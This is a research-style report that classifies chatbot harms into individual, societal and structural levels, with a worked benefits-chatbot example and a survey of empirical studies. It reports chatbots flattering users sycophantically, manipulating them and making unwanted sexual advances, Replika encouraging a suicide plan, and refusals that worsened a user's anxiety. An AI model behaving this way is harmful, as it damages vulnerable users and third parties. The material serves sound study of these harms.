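# Individual, societal and structural harms from chatbots

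## What chatbots are and what counts as harm

A chatbot is a software system that people use mainly by conversing with it in ordinary language. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked out key words in what a person typed and answered with stock phrases. Companies later put scripted chatbots on their websites to answer customers' questions. Most of the chatbots that people now argue about run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. These chatbots can talk about nearly anything. The best known of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT, appeared in November 2022.

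Chatbots can injure a single user, change what a whole population believes, or shift who has the power to set the rules. A common scheme divides these harms into individual, societal and structural ones. No single body defines this scheme, which draws on several overlapping and sometimes conflicting classifications.

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, defines an AI chatbot as an AI system that runs on a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many uses), works mainly through conversation in natural language, and can by design simulate human-like interaction in roles that a person might otherwise fill. These roles range from looking things up to keeping someone company. The chatbot generates replies in real time from the user's input. The replies are mostly text but can include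 images, audio or video, and the system may keep track of earlier conversations and adjust to the user.

McGlynn and colleagues' definition excludes much of what people call chatbots in everyday speech, including customer-service bots, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, stand-alone voice generators, and single-purpose tools such as "nudification" bots, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They want to study systems in which long, human-like dialogue is the main activity, because they think the relationship that develops through conversation contributes to the harm. One odd result is that Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, counts even when it generates fake nudes, since users reach its image generator by talking to it, while a nudification bot that produces the same picture does not.

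They also exclude agents, systems whose main purpose is to carry out tasks on their own. That exclusion is quickly becoming outdated. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 OpenAI was rolling out an always-on agent called Dots to its paying users worldwide, so one subscription now covers both a chatbot and an agent.

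### From language model to product

A language model on its own is not yet a chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues describe six stages of development, taken from the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Developers collect text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train a base model on what is left. The model learns the statistical patterns of that text, good and bad. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites studies that found large amounts of abusive, sexually explicit and discriminatory material in popular training datasets. It adds that only around 7% of the world's languages have a strong presence online, so a model's training data may contain far less about some of its users than about others.

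The third stage is fine-tuning. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust it towards the ones people prefer. They add most safety rules at this stage. Fine-tuning also produces a well-known fault called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. McGlynn and colleagues trace it to rewarding the model for answers people approve of. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the training favours agreement. They argue that developers cannot remove the tendency just by instructing the model to stop, and that it can come back when later training shifts the balance of rewards.

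Next the company builds a system around the model, adding an interface and filters that check inputs and outputs. (GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around it.) The company then releases the model with closed or open weights. Other firms can build on a closed-weight model but cannot alter it, while anyone can download an open-weight model, change it, and run it without the original filters. After release, developers use upvotes, downvotes and measures of engagement to update the model, so a chatbot tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

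Discussions of harm also often focus on human-like design, meaning traits that make a chatbot seem like a person, such as expressing feelings or remembering past conversations. The companion app Replika does both and lets users choose what kind of relationship they want with it.

A harmful reply can originate at any of these stages, and outsiders often cannot tell which. JCOTS notes that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt, and that it is often hard, and sometimes impossible, for them to work out afterwards why it gave a particular answer.

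### How many people use chatbots

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Overall use was 33% in 2024, but Pew worded the question differently then, so the size of the rise is approximate. Searching for information is the most common use, at 42%. Only 10% go to chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Those small shares still matter because JCOTS found that documented cases of emotional harm have generally involved intimate or romantic conversation or mental health support.

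Use also varies widely by product. In the same survey, 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 3% Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to invented characters.

Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, about three in ten used them every day, and about 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a newer survey of 1,211 young people by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which 77% of teenagers had at some time used AI in their free time. The gap between the two surveys probably reflects both growth in use and the difference in their questions. In the newer survey, nearly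 half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

Faisal reported in December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide by OpenAI's count, up from more than 900 million in February. In July, when ChatGPT was less than four years old, OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At this scale, even rare failures can affect many people. A fault that affected one weekly user in a million would affect 1,200 people a week.

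### Harm, risk and bad output

Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. If he reads the packet and ignores the advice, the chatbot has produced a bad output but nobody is harmed. There is still a risk, because the next person may not read the packet. If the man takes the pills and damages his liver, the injury is a harm.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk from harm in much the same way. It defines a risk as the probability that a hazard will occur, and a harm as a setback to people's interests, autonomy or lived experience that has actually happened. When researchers put prepared questions to a chatbot and count the unsafe answers, the count helps to estimate a risk, provided the questions resemble what real users ask, but it does not show that anyone was harmed.

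Fear is harder to classify. Rowe and colleagues count serious anxiety about AI as a setback even where nothing else has gone wrong. This is reasonable, since someone who cannot sleep for worry has lost something, but it makes totals hard to interpret. Their dataset holds 575,000 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which a language model flagged as being about AI harms from a pool of 5.7 million. It mixes accounts of things that happened with fears of things that might. In a hand check, about 70% of the flagged posts concerned an AI harm as the researchers defined it, and they relied on a later sorting step to remove the others. They call the posts partial and noisy traces. The dataset is useful for seeing which complaints are new or growing, but not for counting how many people have been harmed.

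To count as a chatbot harm, a setback must also be caused at least partly by the chatbot, and much of the dispute is over causation. JCOTS cites a *New York Times* tally of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year, yet it finds little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and a tally of cases cannot show whether the chatbot made them worse. But a chatbot can contribute to a death without being the only or main cause. JCOTS concludes that the harm to some users is severe enough for lawmakers to act before the science is settled.

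### Three levels of harm

An individual harm is a setback to identifiable people, whether or not they used the chatbot. For example, a woman suffers an individual harm if a chatbot helps her former partner track her movements.

A societal harm is a setback to something a population shares, such as trust or reliable public information. If millions of people ask a chatbot about a war and get the same slanted account, public debate may suffer even though no single reader loses much.

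A structural harm is a harmful change in the lasting arrangements (markets, institutions, laws, infrastructure) that determine who faces harm and who can prevent it. For example, if a health service closes its telephone advice line because a chatbot is cheaper, patients whom the chatbot fails to help can no longer ring that line for advice.

Writers draw the boundaries between individual, societal and structural harms in different places. McGlynn and colleagues, for example, use "structural or cultural" for the slow normalising of abuse, which fits the societal level as defined here.

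The level of a harm matters first because it changes who can notice it. An injured user, a parent or a doctor may see an individual harm directly, and sometimes has the chat log. Third parties find it harder, since a stalker's victim has no access to the stalker's conversations, and McGlynn and colleagues warn that many victims may not know that any abuse has taken place. No reader can detect the slant in the account of the war from a single conversation. Somebody has to compare a great many conversations, and the companies hold most of them. Anyone who tries to ring the closed advice line will find out that it has closed, but the effects build up over years and across institutions, and by then the staff who ran it have gone.

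Only some of these people can take their case to court. A lawsuit normally needs a claimant with a definite loss and a defendant who can be held responsible for it. Bereaved families can show a definite loss, and JCOTS counted five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as of November 2025. The route to court is less clear in England and Wales, so McGlynn and colleagues propose a new right to sue chatbot services for breaches of human rights, and want consumer protection law to treat chatbots as products. Lawsuits would do little for readers of the slanted account, whose individual losses are too small and vague for a court, so their case has to go to a regulator or a legislature.

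Sometimes the law itself has a gap. As of March 2026, the UK's Online Safety Act covered search services and services on which users share content with one another. Replika is neither, so it fell outside the Act unless it could generate pornography. A user harmed by Replika might still have had a claim under another law, but winning it would not have changed the Act, which only Parliament can amend.

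The remedy depends on the kind of harm. Compensation can help a family, and a court case may push a company into changing one dangerous feature. Slanted answers require testing across many topics and a correction that reaches every user. The patient with no advice line needs the health service to reopen it, and a better safety filter on the chatbot would be a poor substitute. One event can also require several kinds of remedy. When a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the death is an individual harm, while the lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting that JCOTS describes is a structural problem that affects whether anyone learns enough from the death to prevent another.

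## How a harm is assigned to a level

"Individual" and "societal" describe who bears a harm. The writers who made the term "structural" common were mostly asking what produces a harm and whether anyone in particular is to blame for it. The three-level scheme mixes the question of who bears a harm with the question of what produces it, which causes most of the confusion about the structural level.

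### Where the levels come from

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) proposed that violence is present whenever some influence keeps people's actual physical and mental condition below what it could have been. This definition covers more than deliberate killing and wounding. For example, he counted a death from tuberculosis in 1969 as violence because it happened despite all the medicine then available, but he did not count one in the eighteenth century, when it was probably unavoidable.

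Galtung called violence personal, or direct, when someone commits it, and structural, or indirect, when there is no such actor. In his examples, a husband beating his wife is personal violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence. Structural violence appears as unequal power and therefore unequal life chances, for instance in a society whose upper classes live twice as long as its lower classes.

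The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticized this very broad notion of violence in a 2008 book, and a later paper, *Structural Violence*, defends Galtung against each of Coady's criticisms. Galtung's warning that moral rules aimed at intended harm tend to miss unintended harm also applies to chatbots, whether or not "violence" is the right word.

Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) defines the idea more exactly, using the clothing trade as an example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and firms in such a chain press the firms below them to deliver cheaply. The workers at the bottom, some of them 13 or 14 years old, work shifts of 10 to 16 hours. Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when many people and institutions, pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together put large categories of people under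 a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundance. She distinguishes it from one agent's wrongful act and from a state's deliberate repression. In her account, everyone who takes part shares some responsibility, although nobody directed the process or intended its result.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced a structural perspective into the discussion of AI risk. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody wanted. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that in many situations such a change would make little difference, because the surrounding incentives would produce much the same risk anyway.

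Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to illustrate how existing pressures shape the way people build AI systems. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how AI changes the pressures and institutions around it.

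A follow-up essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, notes that structural risks can be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important. This definition leaves the category with vague boundaries, because almost every harm has a structural cause somewhere in its history.

The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, assigns a harm to a level according to whose interests it sets back. A biased facial recognition system that leads the police to discriminate against a man of colour does him an individual harm. The harms to all the people it treats this way add up to a collective harm. Smuha argues that there is also a societal harm beyond that total, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

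She separates them for a practical reason. European law relies largely on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, but some never notice a harm, some lose too little to sue, and some have consented to the practice in exchange for a benefit that the other people it affects don't share.

Other widely used schemes look like level schemes but mainly sort something else. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms in them under five themes:

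- allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups than for others
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment or loss of privacy
- representational harms, such as stereotyping
- social system harms, such as deeper inequality or environmental damage

Shelby and colleagues asked how researchers framed harms at the micro, meso and macro levels of society, but only the last of their five themes is defined by scale.

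*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers of testing, which readers could easily mistake for levels of harm. An evaluator can examine what a system can produce, what happens when people use it, or how it affects the wider systems around it. False information can be studied at all three layers. A test can show that a chatbot makes factual errors, a study of users can show whether the errors mislead anyone, and research on a whole population can look for lost trust in shared media. Weidinger and colleagues add that the boundaries between the layers are gradual.

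The newest of these schemes deals only with emotional harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms by what the system does with emotion (detects it, provokes it, or takes part in a continuing exchange), how long the harm takes to develop, and whether it affects an individual, a group, a third party or a society. With conversational systems, an individual may become attached to something that cannot return the attachment. The third party may be the partner of someone whose chatbot takes their side in every quarrel. At the level of society, companies may exploit widespread loneliness for profit.

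| Scheme | What it sorts | Closest to individual | Closest to societal | Closest to structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galtung | Violence, by whether somebody commits it | Personal (direct) violence | No separate term | Structural (indirect) violence |
| Young | Moral wrongs, by what produces them | One agent's wrongful act | No separate term | Structural injustice |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | AI risks, by cause | Misuse and accident (a single agent as cause) | No separate term | Structure |
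| Smuha | Harms, by whose interest suffers | Individual and collective harm | Societal harm | Partly covered by societal harm |
| Shelby and colleagues | Harms, by kind | Allocative, quality-of-service and interpersonal harm | Representational and social system harm | Social system harm |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Tests, by what they examine | Human interaction | Systemic impact | Systemic impact |
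| Ifländer and colleagues | Emotional harms, by system, duration and where they land | Individual and third party | Group and society | No separate level; "structural" describes long-term harm |

No row in the table has a separate term in each of the last three columns. The schemes that classify harms by who bears them have no separate category for damage to institutions, and the earlier writers on structure have no term for a loss that a whole population shares.

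### What "structural" can mean

McGlynn and colleagues write that chatbot abuse of women and girls is often "structurally produced" by how companies build and govern chatbots and what they optimise them to do. "Structural" here means roughly "by design". Sycophancy, for example, can lead a chatbot to continue whatever story the user begins, including one of sexual violence.

That is nearly the opposite of what Young meant. A company chose the design and could choose another, and McGlynn and colleagues want a new criminal offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot, which makes sense only if there is somebody to prosecute. The two meanings would overlap if any company that made its chatbot less compliant would lose its users to a rival, because the pressure to keep chatbots compliant would then be structural in Young's sense too.

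Ifländer and colleagues call long-term emotional harms structural because these harms reshape the conditions under which a person feels and deals with others. On this view, a man could suffer a structural harm if he talked every evening for two years to a companion chatbot that never disagreed with him, and then found his friends unbearable. The change would be deep and perhaps lasting, but it would affect only one person. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that societal harms "scale into structural risks", using "structural" to refer to the emotions and politics of whole populations.

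A change in background institutions, such as the closing of the health service's advice line, affects people who have never used the chatbot, and it can happen without a bad design or a distressed user.

From here on, this report uses "structural harm" only in this institutional sense, to mean a harmful change in lasting arrangements. The level of a harm doesn't depend on its cause. A woman whose companion app sends her unwanted sexual messages has suffered an individual harm, even if the company's business model caused it. The man who can no longer stand his friends has also suffered an individual harm.

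The narrow meaning has drawbacks. It can make harms by design look like private misfortunes, which McGlynn and colleagues object to when companies blame users. It also puts a slow change in someone's character at the same level as a passing upset, so severity and duration have to be recorded separately. And because it requires a change, it leaves out existing injustice. If an agency has always served people with poor English badly, and its new chatbot serves them equally badly, the chatbot has done no structural harm in the narrow sense, though Galtung would still see structural violence.

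Defining the structural level more broadly, by cause, would make it less useful, because nearly every chatbot harm has a design decision or a commercial pressure behind it and would therefore qualify.

### Sums, or something different in kind

Ifländer and colleagues hold that harms at higher levels are "qualitatively different in kind" and involve injustices with no counterpart in any single case. If a chatbot harms ten thousand people and their society is worse off, the society's loss is, in their view, more than the ten thousand losses added together.

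Their best example is stereotyping. If software that detects emotions reads one angry woman as sad, it has made a mistake. If it tends to attribute sadness to women and aggression to men when the material is identical, as studies they cite have found, it treats one group's anger as less real than another's. That pattern can be seen only across many readings.

But their own table of harms fits the claim poorly. It lists privacy violation at the individual, group and societal levels, and amplification of a user's ideology at the individual and societal levels. A million privacy violations may well lead to something worse, such as people no longer daring to speak freely, but the violations themselves look like a sum of individual harms.

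The opposite view is that a society's loss is always the sum of its members' losses, since only people can suffer it. Some harms clearly work this way, including Smuha's collective harm, which is defined as such a sum. The nine-type scheme in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) falls somewhere in between. It treats damage to public health as a distinct concept from a decline in someone's personal health, but adds that the first is likely to follow when the second affects many people.

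The sum view is harder to defend in the earlier example of a slanted account of a war, where each reader loses almost nothing. A defender could reply that each reader also loses by living among millions of misinformed fellow citizens, and that the total is correct once this loss is included. That may be so, but each person's loss then depends on how many others read the same account, so studying one reader and multiplying would not give the total. For example, misleading a hundred voters may not change an election result, but misleading ten thousand may reverse it.

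Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, offer a more formal test of whether one category of harm reduces to others. They remove a category from their list of 66 harm types and ask whether the rest can still express every harm without losing moral meaning. If they cannot, the category stays. All their categories passed. This is weak evidence that the categories are irreducible, because Khan and Prithula were judging their own list, and because a category can help describe what is wrong without naming a separate loss. Smuha's societal harm has a similar problem. An interest in living among equals is real, but it is hard to say how much it should add to the losses of the people who suffered discrimination.

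Every loss may ultimately fall on some person, and some losses may also arise only when many cases combine. The levels depend only on this second possibility. A harm belongs above the individual level if going through the victims one at a time would miss part of it or fail to repair it.

### A procedure, worked through on a benefits chatbot

Three questions are enough to place most harms.

1. Who bears the harm? List everyone who has lost something, including people who never used the chatbot. Each of these losses is an individual harm.
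2. If every one of these people received full compensation, would any harm remain? If so, part of the harm lies above the individual level.
3. If the operator withdrew this chatbot tomorrow, would that remaining harm persist, and what would keep it in place? If the answer is a lasting arrangement, such as a closed office, a long contract or a changed law, the harm is structural. Otherwise it is societal.

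The compensation question follows from Smuha's idea of a harm that goes beyond the sum of individual harms. The withdrawal question adapts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that some risks remain even if one agent changes its behaviour.

A hypothetical government agency launches a chatbot to advise people on which benefits they can claim. In its first year, 200,000 people use it, and 2% of them, or 4,000 people, get wrong advice. Half of them check with a friend or a charity and ignore the wrong advice. The other 2,000 act on it, mostly by not claiming money they are entitled to.

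The 2,000 people who ignored the wrong advice received a bad output but were unharmed, apart from some wasted time. The 2,000 who acted on it each suffered an individual harm, which totals £1 million if each lost £500. Their children and landlords may also have lost something, and they belong on the list as third parties.

Full compensation would put all of this right, so the lost money stays at the individual level however large the total. Even if the agency can trace only 1,400 of the 2,000 victims, perhaps because it deletes old conversations, the losses of the other 600 are still individual harms. "Everyone" in the second question includes victims who are identifiable only in principle.

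**Public trust.** After newspapers report the errors, people who have never used the chatbot begin to doubt what the agency tells them, and some stop applying for benefits. Anyone who loses money as a result has suffered another individual harm and is added to the list. If the agency compensates them too, it will probably win back some goodwill, but fewer people will believe its next letter to half a million households about a change in the rules. That loss of credibility affects how well the agency can serve everyone.

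The loss of trust would persist for a while after the chatbot was withdrawn, because people would remember what happened. The harm is societal rather than structural because no institution or rule keeps it in place.

In a related example from Smuha, officials use AI to help decide on matters such as welfare benefits but lack the knowledge to judge its results. If nobody can properly answer for the decisions, the rule of law suffers, including for people who never apply for anything. Whether this harm is societal or structural depends on the third question. It would be structural if the agency had rewritten its procedures so that officials no longer had the power to overrule the system.

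Six months after launching the chatbot, the agency closes its telephone advice line to save money, lets the trained staff go and gives up the building. Some former callers cannot use a website, and others have cases too complicated to type out. This harm is structural because next month's callers would still have nobody to ring, even if the agency compensated everyone who has missed a payment so far or withdrew the chatbot.

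This harm would have been structural even if the chatbot had never made a mistake. The 4,000 people would not have been wrongly advised and there would have been no newspaper story, but people who cannot use the chatbot would still have no advice. Improving a chatbot's answers therefore does not by itself reduce this kind of harm. The agency might also replace the withdrawn chatbot with another company's product of the same quality, because it no longer has the staff to do anything else. The change of supplier would then leave the risk about the same, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would predict.

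Whether a change is "lasting" is a matter of judgement. If the agency had moved its telephone staff to another floor and could reopen the line within a week, the closure would be a disruption. The closure is much harder to reverse after the staff have found other jobs, but there is no exact date on which a disruption becomes a lasting change.

A single event can appear at all three levels. Suppose the chatbot tells a woman with a part-time job that she cannot claim housing support. She tries to check by telephone but finds the line closed, so she drops her claim, loses £500 and falls behind with her rent. She later describes this on local radio. Her arrears are an individual harm, and the listeners' loss of confidence in the agency adds to a societal one. The closure of the telephone line is structural, and it made the chatbot's error more damaging because she could not check the answer.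 An analyst should record each of these separately rather than assign the whole case to the highest level involved, but should count the £500 only once in the total.

The procedure is weakest when the hypothetical remedies are least realistic. No payment compensates for a death, so the second question becomes whether anything else would still be wrong if the family could have the person back. The third question requires guessing what an institution would do next.

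### Sorting by topic or by the chatbot's role

The Stanford Center for Digital Health's workshop report *AI Safety* recommends separating the harmful outcomes of chatbots from the mechanisms that produce them and from the social and developmental contexts that shape users' experiences. Many disagreements about classification come from mixing these three. The individual, societal and structural levels describe outcomes, while other schemes describe other aspects of the same events.

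*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, is the largest collection of AI risks and sorts them mainly by topic. It gathers 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and places each in one of seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which divide into 24 subdomains. It also sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system goes into use. The sources attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else.

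These percentages show what people write about and are weak evidence of how often harm happens, but they are useful for spotting gaps in coverage. False or misleading information makes up 3% of the listed risks, while pollution of the information ecosystem makes up only 1%. The average source covers about 8 of the 24 subdomains.

A harm's topic and its level are largely independent. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) divides harms into four categories, including loss of liberty, and notes that each has both an individual and a societal form. In the repository, the benefits chatbot's wrong advice belongs under false or misleading information, whether the harm is the money 2,000 people lost or the public's loss of confidence. The closed phone line has no obvious place there, because it is not misinformation and the subdomain for governance failure concerns weak regulation of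 AI.

Some topic lists cover only one level, which avoids the problem of assigning harms to levels. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, for example, identifies 11 groups of harm to users, including loss of privacy and emotional manipulation, and excludes societal and environmental harms. A list like this is easier to apply, but it would miss harms to people who don't use chatbots.

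McGlynn and colleagues sort abuse by what the chatbot does. In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot initiates the abuse, as when a companion chatbot sends unwanted sexual messages. In chatbot-enabled abuse, it helps a user harm somebody, for instance by giving detailed advice on stalking a former partner. In chatbot-simulated abuse, it acts out a scene such as rape or incest with the user. In chatbot-normalising abuse, it agrees with or plays down hostile claims about women.

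These roles are more useful than the levels for judging which safeguard might work. Refusing dangerous requests could stop much enabled abuse, but it does little against driven abuse, where the user has requested nothing.

The roles match the levels only loosely. Driven abuse mostly harms the user and enabled abuse mostly harms a third party, so both usually produce individual harms. Normalising abuse mainly threatens shared attitudes, which makes it societal. Simulated abuse is the hardest to assign to a level. McGlynn and colleagues argue that it can desensitise users and serve as rehearsal for real violence. If a user goes on to attack someone, the victim suffers an individual harm, and if many users come to take such violence less seriously, the harm is societal. Until one of these happens, the role-play only risks harming others, although it may already have harmed the user.

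### Whether people agree when they code harms

A classification is of limited use if two careful people classify the same case differently. There is some evidence on whether people agree about the kind of harm, but very little on whether they agree about its level.

Abercrombie and colleagues checked how closely their annotators agreed. Over nine rounds between February and April 2024, their working group produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 real incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The group used disagreements to find and rewrite unclear definitions. They expected the average score to rise as the wording improved, but never to reach 1.

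Even a high score would not show that people agree about levels. The annotators chose among types of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological. The psychological type covers damage to an individual, an organisation or a society, so two annotators could both choose it and disagree about who was harmed. The annotators also belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, so outsiders might agree less.

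In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) asked 251 students to read short invented scenarios about biased AI in hiring and medical diagnosis and to choose up to two likely harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Each student judged two of the 40 scenarios, so each scenario had about a dozen annotators. Tantalaki and colleagues kept a harm if at least half of the annotators chose it. If no harm reached half, they kept the most popular one, so a harm could enter the results without majority support.

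The researchers removed social system harms from the list before the study began, because such diffuse effects are hard to trace to particular decisions in building a system. The students therefore did not judge the one category that corresponds to the higher levels.

Automated coding has a similar limitation. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on 13 categories of harm, each on a five-grade severity scale from negligible to catastrophic. A single model may well apply the categories more consistently than a changing group of volunteers, but its ratings can still be wrong. It also rates one incident at a time, and MIT warns that the ratings miss diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

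Agreement on levels would not be difficult to measure directly. Researchers could give several coders the same case files, ask them the three questions separately, and calculate an agreement score for each question. Coders would probably agree most about who lost something and least about withdrawal. They could accept every fact about the benefits chatbot and still disagree about whether the agency would ever reopen its phone line.

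## Harm to users and the people around them

A single chatbot answer can harm a user, as can months of replies that each look acceptable. Users can also reveal things that later hurt them, or act on what they read in ways that hurt other people. The evidence comes mainly from case reports, chat logs and trials, which support different kinds of conclusions. A case report shows that a harm may occur, a log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, and a randomised trial shows the average effect on a group, usually over a few weeks.

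### One bad answer

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who told the companion app Replika about a plan to die the next day. Replika advised the user to do it mindfully, treating a threat of suicide as an ordinary plan.

The same bad answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, illustrate this with short stories composed from survey answers. In two of them, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion to a user at a difficult moment. John, who is restless but coping, loses some of his trust in the chatbot. Leah, who struggles with her body image, reads that she should "regain discipline" and suffers physical harm.

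Refusing to answer can also harm users, so a filter that blocks every sensitive question carries its own risks. One person in the survey asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot's poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse.

Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 people in 2024 and analysed 290 incidents from 279 of them. About 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT. The researchers identified 19 kinds of chatbot behaviour (such as misinformation, emotional insensitivity and excessive positivity), 21 psychological impacts (such as distress, social withdrawal and attachment to the chatbot) and 15 kinds of context, including past trauma and a lack of social connections. About half of the incidents interfered with the person's daily life, and in 7.6% the effects lasted a year or more.

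These figures cannot show how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited only people who had lived with mental health problems and had a bad experience with a chatbot. The survey is most useful for the details about users that seldom appear in a transcript, such as a past eating disorder in someone asking for a diet plan.

Zhang and colleagues' Replika study counts harmful behaviour by the chatbot but does not measure its effects on users. The team downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest online forum for Replika users, and extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had shared, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. Together they marked 10,371 excerpts, or 29%, as containing harmful behaviour, which falls into six categories.

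| Category | Share of harmful instances | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assault, encouragement of crime |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Ignoring the user's feelings, control, manipulation, "infidelity" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudiced remarks |
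| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drug use, self-harm or suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Watching the user, or claiming to |

The 29% comes from screenshots that users chose to post, and few people post a dull chat, so it doesn't measure the share of Replika conversations that harm people. GPT-4o also seems to have flagged more excerpts than the researchers would have, since they found harmful behaviour in only 454 of the 2,000 they coded by hand, or 23%. The total also includes "potential harm", where no user reported any distress. Replika's claim that the French Open is a golf tournament counts as misinformation, even though it probably hurt no one.

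Zhang and colleagues also give the chatbot one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user without provocation is a perpetrator. One that brings up drug use but leaves the user to act on it is an instigator. If the user starts the harmful behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator when it helps or joins in, and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. McGlynn and colleagues' types of abuse partly overlap with these roles, but the enabler role makes it easier to see how a chatbot can contribute to harm just by being agreeable.

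### How acceptable replies add up

A single sycophantic reply rarely looks dangerous. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

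Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such agreement, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The agreeable reply reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%. The effect was about the same whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a person, and whether its tone was warm or neutral.

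These are intentions measured straight after one exchange, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore be because the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise.

Participants trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This preference gives companies little commercial reason to remove sycophancy. The people who get the most flattery may also be the most likely to return.

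Human-like design can have a similar effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted how strongly an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it wrote, to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to effusive. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

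At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Across the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end these people wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

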